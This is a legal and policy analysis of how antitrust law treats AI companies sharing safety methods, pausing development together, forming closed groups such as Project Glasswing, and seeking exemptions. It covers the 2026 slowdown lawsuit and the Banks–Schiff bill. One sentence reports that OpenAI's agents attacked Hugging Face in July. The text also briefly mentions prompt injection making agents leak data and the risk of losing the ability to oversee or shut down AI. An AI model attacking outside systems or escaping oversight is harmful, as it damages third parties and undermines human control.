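| Both firms delay their releases | Earlier access to a new model | Probably the per se rule | Probably a restriction by object |

Sharing attack data or a recipe is legally far safer because each firm remains free to sell the best model it can, as soon as it can. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly expects a court to view companies that slow development together very differently from companies that fund joint safety research but set their own timetables.

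If Firm A sends Firm B a prompt that defeated its safeguards, Firm B can fix the flaw in its own way. Customers get a safer product and lose nothing. Warnings about dangerous capabilities need more care because they may concern unreleased models. For example, "Our next model, due in March, can plan a biological attack" is a useful warning, but it also includes a launch date. Firm A could describe the capability and the test that revealed it without giving the date.

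Giving Firm B the recipe should increase competition. Before the transfer, only Firm A can offer a model with 1% harmful answers and 2% needless refusals. Afterwards, customers can get similar results from either firm, and Firm A may have to lower its price. Firm A can ask Firm B to pay for the recipe and keep it confidential, since few companies would share a trade secret without those terms. But it can't ask Firm B to charge at least as much for its model as Firm A does, or to give up its own research on refusals.

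A promise to share every future method immediately would be riskier than a single transfer because, as with the carmakers' licence, it would weaken the incentive to invent. Swapping two finished methods doesn't have that effect. If the firms delay sharing new methods to protect the inventor's reward, the delay should cover only the method, so that each firm can sell products that use it whenever it likes.

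Suppose the firms agree that neither will cut needless refusals below 2%. They might say this frees their engineers to work on catastrophic risks. Their customers would get two products that had stopped improving, as buyers of diesel cars did. An American court would look for a lawful joint venture that needed the restriction, and there isn't one here.

A minimum standard is much easier to defend than a ceiling. If the firms agree that their models will give harmful answers to no more than 2% of the test requests, Firm A can still advertise its 1%. But such a standard can cause other problems if smaller companies can't afford to meet it.

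An agreement to delay releases is the hardest to defend. Suppose Firm A's next model will be ready in March and Firm B's in June, and the firms agree to release both in June after more testing. Firm A's customers wait three extra months, and Firm B no longer loses business by being late. Even if the testing is valuable, the firms have agreed to limit output.

The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract requiring all of them to stop could be ruled illegal per se. Under an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor,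 who tells everyone when to stop. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work. If a law required the pause, the companies would only be obeying it, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

A private pause has a further difficulty, which Felstead calls the "real quagmire". The companies wouldn't trust each other without clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement. The companies could more easily deny an informal agreement in court, but it would also be much easier to break.

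### When a closed group excludes its rivals

Sharing that helps every member of a group can still harm companies outside it. A company acting alone can usually choose whom it deals with, but when competitors jointly refuse to deal with a rival, a court may treat this as an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply store. The Supreme Court ruled that such expulsions are not always automatically illegal (illegal "per se"). It suggested that the per se rule should apply where the group has market power or exclusive access to something rivals need to compete. In other cases, a court should normally weigh the harm against the benefits.

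A current dispute concerns Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic formed to find security flaws using Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. More than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the security company CrowdStrike, got access to a preview version. They were to use it only to find and fix flaws in critical software, and they were to share what they learned with one another.

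Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, argues that the project risks breaking section 1 in two ways. Its members exchange technical information privately, which could lead them to behave alike in the market. They also get a head start in securing their products. Google can use Mythos to repair its browser while its smaller competitors can't, and CrowdStrike has an advantage over security firms that weren't invited. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also outside the group. Singh thinks a court could find a concerted refusal to deal, which might be illegal per se. She also notes that it was unclear how companies qualified for membership.

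The objection about information seems the weaker of the two. A description of a flaw in an operating system doesn't reveal anybody's prices, and members need it to fix their software. The objection would be stronger if members also discussed future products.

The objection about exclusion depends on who chose the members. If Anthropic alone decided who could use its model, Mythos, the arrangement looks like a supplier choosing its customers, even though some of those customers compete with one another. If Google had helped to keep its own competitors out, the case for calling it a boycott would be much stronger. A plaintiff would also have to show that outsiders needed Mythos to compete and couldn't get similar help elsewhere.

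Security is a reasonable ground for limiting access at first, because an attacker could use the same model to break into the same systems, but this reason weakens over time. Anthropic could reduce the legal risk by publishing its criteria for access, admitting smaller companies that meet them, and ending the exclusive period once members have repaired the worst flaws. Singh recommends that the companies ask the Justice Department for its view of the arrangement.

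Similar precautions would help the Frontier Model Forum if it ever started sharing recipes. A company outside the Forum already misses the jailbreak warnings, and it could also lose customers if six larger competitors pooled the methods that made their models better. The Forum would have a stronger legal position if it opened the exchange to any developer that met published security standards and contributed its own methods.

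Companies can also use safety standards to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a fire safety association's meeting with recruits, who voted against approving plastic tubing. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust liability. Cohere's complaint about a safety "cartel" would have a serious legal basis if the leading laboratories rigged a common test in the same way.

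### The lawsuit over slower AI development

On 18 September 2026, AI users filed a proposed class action in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. The lawsuit concerns the pace of AI development, and the plaintiffs don't challenge the sharing of safety methods.

Four named plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, and that this made the subscriptions worth less than they would have been under full competition. They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) gives the fullest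 account. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to all four asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their argument against a private agreement to slow down resembles the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

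That argument is strong if there was an agreement, but the public evidence for one is thin. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Agreeing with a rival's opinion isn't the same as promising to delay a product, and OpenAI can keep its pledge to host evaluators without its competitors' help. OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, well before the essay appeared, which suggests it had its own reasons to slow down. The plaintiffs will need more definite evidence, such as private messages about training limits or release dates.

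AI subscribers will probably also have to show that the slowdown harmed them. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. Subscribers may find it just as hard to prove which model they would have been using without the slowdown, and when.

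The companies didn't immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. The defence reported since then has been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which would normally take a dispute out of court. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). No ruling has been reported on whether the four companies made an unlawful agreement.

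In November a group of non-profits made the opposite demand, suing the companies and Meta under California's law on unfair business practices and asking a court to stop the development of more advanced models (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). If the non-profits won, the companies could all stop at once without violating section 1, because they would be obeying a court order.

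## Safe harbours, agency guidance and proposed exemptions

Most exchanges of safety methods are probably lawful already, but a company that relies on its own reading of the law can still be sued. A safe harbour, set by a law or an agency, lowers that risk by removing or reducing the penalties for a defined class of conduct. An antitrust exemption goes further and removes antitrust liability for the conduct. The existing safe harbours suit companies starting a new joint research project better than a company that wants to hand over a finished method.

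### Joint research under American law

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. It also limits a successful plaintiff to its actual losses, plus interest and legal fees, if the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A customer who lost $50 million would get $50 million in damages instead of $150 million. The government publishes the companies' names and the venture's general aims, but not its technical details.

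*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify as joint ventures under the act, because its definition includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The definition excludes agreements that restrict output, so Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that companies that want to slow development together would be only partly protected.

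The act also generally doesn't cover an agreement that requires a company to share inventions it made outside the venture, and this exclusion matters more for Firm A. The act could cover Firm A and Firm B developing a better recipe together, but probably not a contract under which Firm A hands over its existing recipe. Firm A would lose the limit on damages but little else, since a court would probably apply the rule of reason to the handover anyway.

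According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the notice requirement also causes a practical problem because researchers often need to talk before anyone has drafted a contract, when there is nothing to notify.

### Asking the Justice Department first

A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department replies with a business review letter stating its present intentions. In 2000, for example, it said it did not intend to challenge a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

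This is the American protection that best fits Firm A's finished recipe. Firm A could explain what it would hand over, what it would charge Firm B, and which commercial details it would leave out. A favourable letter would make a federal case very unlikely as long as the companies kept to the plan. But the department could change its mind, and the letter wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing.

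Writers in Just Security object that reviews often take months. That delay is far too long for a jailbreak that attackers are already using, but it matters less for a training recipe that competitors would need two years to discover themselves.

### The cybersecurity precedent

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC tried to reassure companies whose lawyers had warned them against sharing information about cyberattacks. In a joint policy statement, the agencies said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". As Mondaq explains, the statement concerns technical information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. Its reassurance does not extend to exchanges of prices, customer details or strategic plans.

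The statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or states, and companies remained uncertain. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Companies can also help each other prevent or investigate an attack, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes.

The exemption covers threats to computer systems and the information on them. A defence against prompt injection might qualify, because attackers use prompt injection to make AI agents leak data or misuse software. Training a model to refuse requests for biological weapons would not qualify, because it protects people rather than computers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant AI research, but recommends that Congress add an express exemption.

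Companies also need to check that the act is still in force. It lapsed when its original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026, so any protection after that date depends on another renewal.

### The EU's exemption for joint research

The EU's block exemption for joint research automatically exempts agreements that meet its conditions from the ban in Article 101. The current regulation took effect in July 2023 and runs until June 2035. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign.

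All partners must have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. If they plan to use the results separately, each must also give the others any existing know-how that is indispensable for doing so. The owner can charge for this know-how, but not so much that it effectively blocks access.

The access condition could spread safety methods well. Suppose Firm A and Firm B develop a new recipe that works only with Firm A's existing grading rules. To use the exemption, Firm A would have to share those rules with Firm B. But joining the project is voluntary, so a company that wants to protect its know-how may stay out.

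The market-share limit is likely to exclude the collaborations that matter most. If Firm A has 20% of the market and Firm B has 15%, their combined share is over the limit. Their project could still be legal, but they would have to assess it themselves under Article 101 and defend that assessment if the European Commission disagreed. The exemption also doesn't protect agreements that fix prices, limit output or stop a partner from doing its own research after the project ends.

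The table shows how each protection applies to two arrangements. In one, Firm A gives its finished recipe to Firm B, and in the other, the two firms develop a new one together.

| Protection | Handing over the finished recipe | Developing a new recipe together |
|---|---|---|
| NCRPA | Probably not covered | Rule of reason; single damages after notice |
| Business review letter | Available, but binds no private plaintiff | Available, with the same limit |
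| 2014 policy statement | Covers only defences against cyberattacks | The same |
| 2015 Act, if in force | Covers only defences against cyberattacks | The same |
| EU block exemption | Not covered; separate rules govern licences | Covered up to a 25% combined share, with shared access to results |

### The guidelines the agencies withdrew

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies weighed a joint project's benefits against its harm to competition. They also described safety zones in which the agencies would not normally challenge a project. One covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.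 Another covered research projects with at least three comparable, independent rivals. In its comments to the agencies, TechFreedom (2026) called the research zone "comparatively narrow, static, and under-theorized".

The leading AI developers probably lost less protection than the withdrawal suggests, because the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would together have held well over 20% of any market for frontier models. Firm A and Firm B might still have fitted the research zone if three other laboratories were doing similar work. Every company did lose an official explanation that it could show to a worried lawyer.

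According to the American Action Forum, the agencies justified the withdrawal partly by saying that the guidelines didn't address new technology, including AI. That was a fair criticism of a document from 2000, but the agencies did not replace it. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, dissented.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. According to the Justice Department, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its Antitrust Division, said procompetitive collaborations were "not only permissible but also encouraged". The announcement listed algorithmic pricing and information sharing as possible topics but didn't mention AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, devoted its comment to AI safety, and RAND and several other groups also asked for guidance on it.

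The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The agencies had not issued a replacement by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still urging them to do so.

New guidance would help most if it included examples close to what engineers want to do. For instance, the agencies could state that they don't expect to challenge a company for giving a competitor a safety method if neither company accepts limits on its prices, products or release dates. Courts might find the guidance persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it, and a later administration could withdraw it, as happened in 2024.

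### Felstead's reforms

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the NCRPA to permit some restrictions on output. Companies would have to link each restriction to a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the restriction would be temporary and open to review. The amendment would mainly help companies that want to pause development, since sharing a safety method doesn't restrict output.

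Felstead's proposal for an exemption modelled on the 2015 Act would do more to help companies share safety methods. It would cover information about risks from frontier models, which could include research on how to reduce them. He would also have the agencies restore their guidelines with explicit safe harbours for safety research, and encourage laboratories to ask for business reviews.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

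Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines on 23 July 2026. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a way to share threat information and defend against Chinese espionage. Google is the only frontier developer among the supporters quoted there.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is broader than that description. Companies could exchange "information or assistance" relating to six kinds of risk:

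- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

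Under the bill, assistance includes software, data and staff, and the permitted purposes include preventing and mitigating a risk. The bill therefore covers safety methods as well as threats, even at disclosure level 5.

Firm A's recipe might still not qualify. The companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. The recipe fits in that it makes models less likely to help with biological weapons, but it also reduces needless refusals, which is a commercial benefit. Firm B would have to use the recipe for security and maintain reasonable controls to limit other uses, but it could hardly prevent customers from noticing that its chatbot had become more helpful.

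Firm A couldn't avoid the problem by sharing only the part that concerns weapons, since the same training produces both benefits. The companies could argue that better service is a side effect rather than a purpose, but they would have to prove it, because the bill puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the exemption.

Payment creates a similar difficulty, because a plaintiff can argue that Firm A was acting for profit if it charges $10 million for the recipe or swaps it for a method it wants for its own product. The exemption is therefore least certain for the deals most likely to persuade a company to share. Congress could fix this by exempting the sharing of methods whose main purpose is security and expressly allowing payment, while still excluding any agreement on prices, products or release dates.

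The bill also exempts agreements to delay or limit AI development whose only purpose is to reduce a listed risk. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, and the department could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the risks overall. Exempting these agreements would change competition law much more than allowing companies to exchange a method. The bill's explicit statement that it doesn't permit price fixing or boycotts applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, so Congress should extend it to delays.

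### Did the exemption enter the defence bill?

The sponsors also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Representative Bob Latta drafted a similar text for the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). His text would give companies less certainty than the Senate's because it would deny protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies weren't acting in good faith.

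Schiff and Banks submitted their amendment on 13 July, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026). The order left the amendment available for later consideration but did not adopt it. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year.

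A filing or a deal between negotiators does not change the law. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version. There was therefore no final text that could have contained the exemption. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled at the same time as defence spending. The separate Banks–Schiff bill will expire with this Congress in January unless it passes first.

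### Amodei's waiver and the case against it

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety measures, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request by AI companies for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Even a waiver that covers only a narrow set of risks could let companies agree on how fast they develop AI, which is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

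Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected liability exemptions, which would protect an AI company from claims by people its model harmed. His position doesn't settle whether the companies should get an antitrust waiver, which would protect them from claims that they had agreed not to compete.

Ferguson was suspicious of the companies' request. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, according to Mondaq. He was suggesting that the largest companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and permission to coordinate with each other. The concern also applies to a closed group that shares methods. The Banks–Schiff bill doesn't require such a group to admit other developers, though Congress could add that condition.

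Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Her argument supports holding each company responsible for its own model, but it doesn't show how a company with weak safeguards would learn to build better ones.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He is very probably right about handing over a recipe. But a private plaintiff could still sue, and a company can take years to win such a case. Gail Slater, who led the division after him, supports the Banks–Schiff bill and considers its exemption well crafted to limit the risk to competition.

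OpenAI is less interested in a waiver than Anthropic is, and its policy chief said the companies' safety talks didn't need one. This suggests that some useful cooperation is possible without a waiver. It doesn't directly contradict Amodei's view, since companies can lawfully discuss tests and standards without being free to agree on a slower pace. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, similarly argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

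In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to a question about companies that coordinate to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt business reviews. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can revise it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. The experts weren't asked about sharing safety methods, which is easier to defend than a slowdown.

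Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the Antitrust Division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Companies could learn a good deal about their legal risk by asking for one. Firm A, for example, could bring a two-page description of its recipe and the terms on which it would share it. No frontier developer appears to have publicly requested a business review for such an exchange.

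### Is antitrust fear the main obstacle?

The best evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation concerns Chinese developers' copying of American models. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect the copying, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The companies held back despite a strong commercial reason to cooperate. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from clearer protection, but his account is specific and he gave it to Congress.

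Other evidence is weaker. A Just Security article reports that laboratory employees often blame in-house lawyers when speaking off the record. Its writers helped develop the proposal behind the Banks–Schiff bill, and they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats this in its comments, but neither offers evidence of the companies' reasons. The companies could just as easily have wanted to keep unreleased products away from a competitor.

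Fear of antitrust law can't explain why a company doesn't publish a safety method. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a company can publish a method without one. Companies withhold methods because the methods earn money or because publishing them would help attackers. A company needs a private exchange with competitors only in the second case, and antitrust advice could stop that exchange.

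A rough calculation shows that an antitrust exemption would barely change a firm's incentive to share a valuable method. In the earlier example, Firm A earned $120 million by keeping its method secret and $15 million by sharing it immediately, so sharing cost it $105 million. If its lawyers also see a 2% chance of an antitrust case that would cost $100 million, the expected cost of sharing rises by $2 million to $107 million. A perfect exemption would remove only that $2 million, and Firm A would still keep the method secret. Even if the expected antitrust cost were ten times as high, at $20 million, it would be far less than the $105 million in lost sales.

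Now suppose Firm A has a method that only makes a model less likely to help with a biological weapon. The method attracts no customers, and publishing it would show attackers what to avoid. Firm A would lose no income by explaining it privately to Firm B, so the $2 million legal risk could be the main obstacle. The method also has a single purpose, so the Banks–Schiff exemption would probably cover it. If Congress passed the bill, companies would be more likely to start sharing methods like this than any others.
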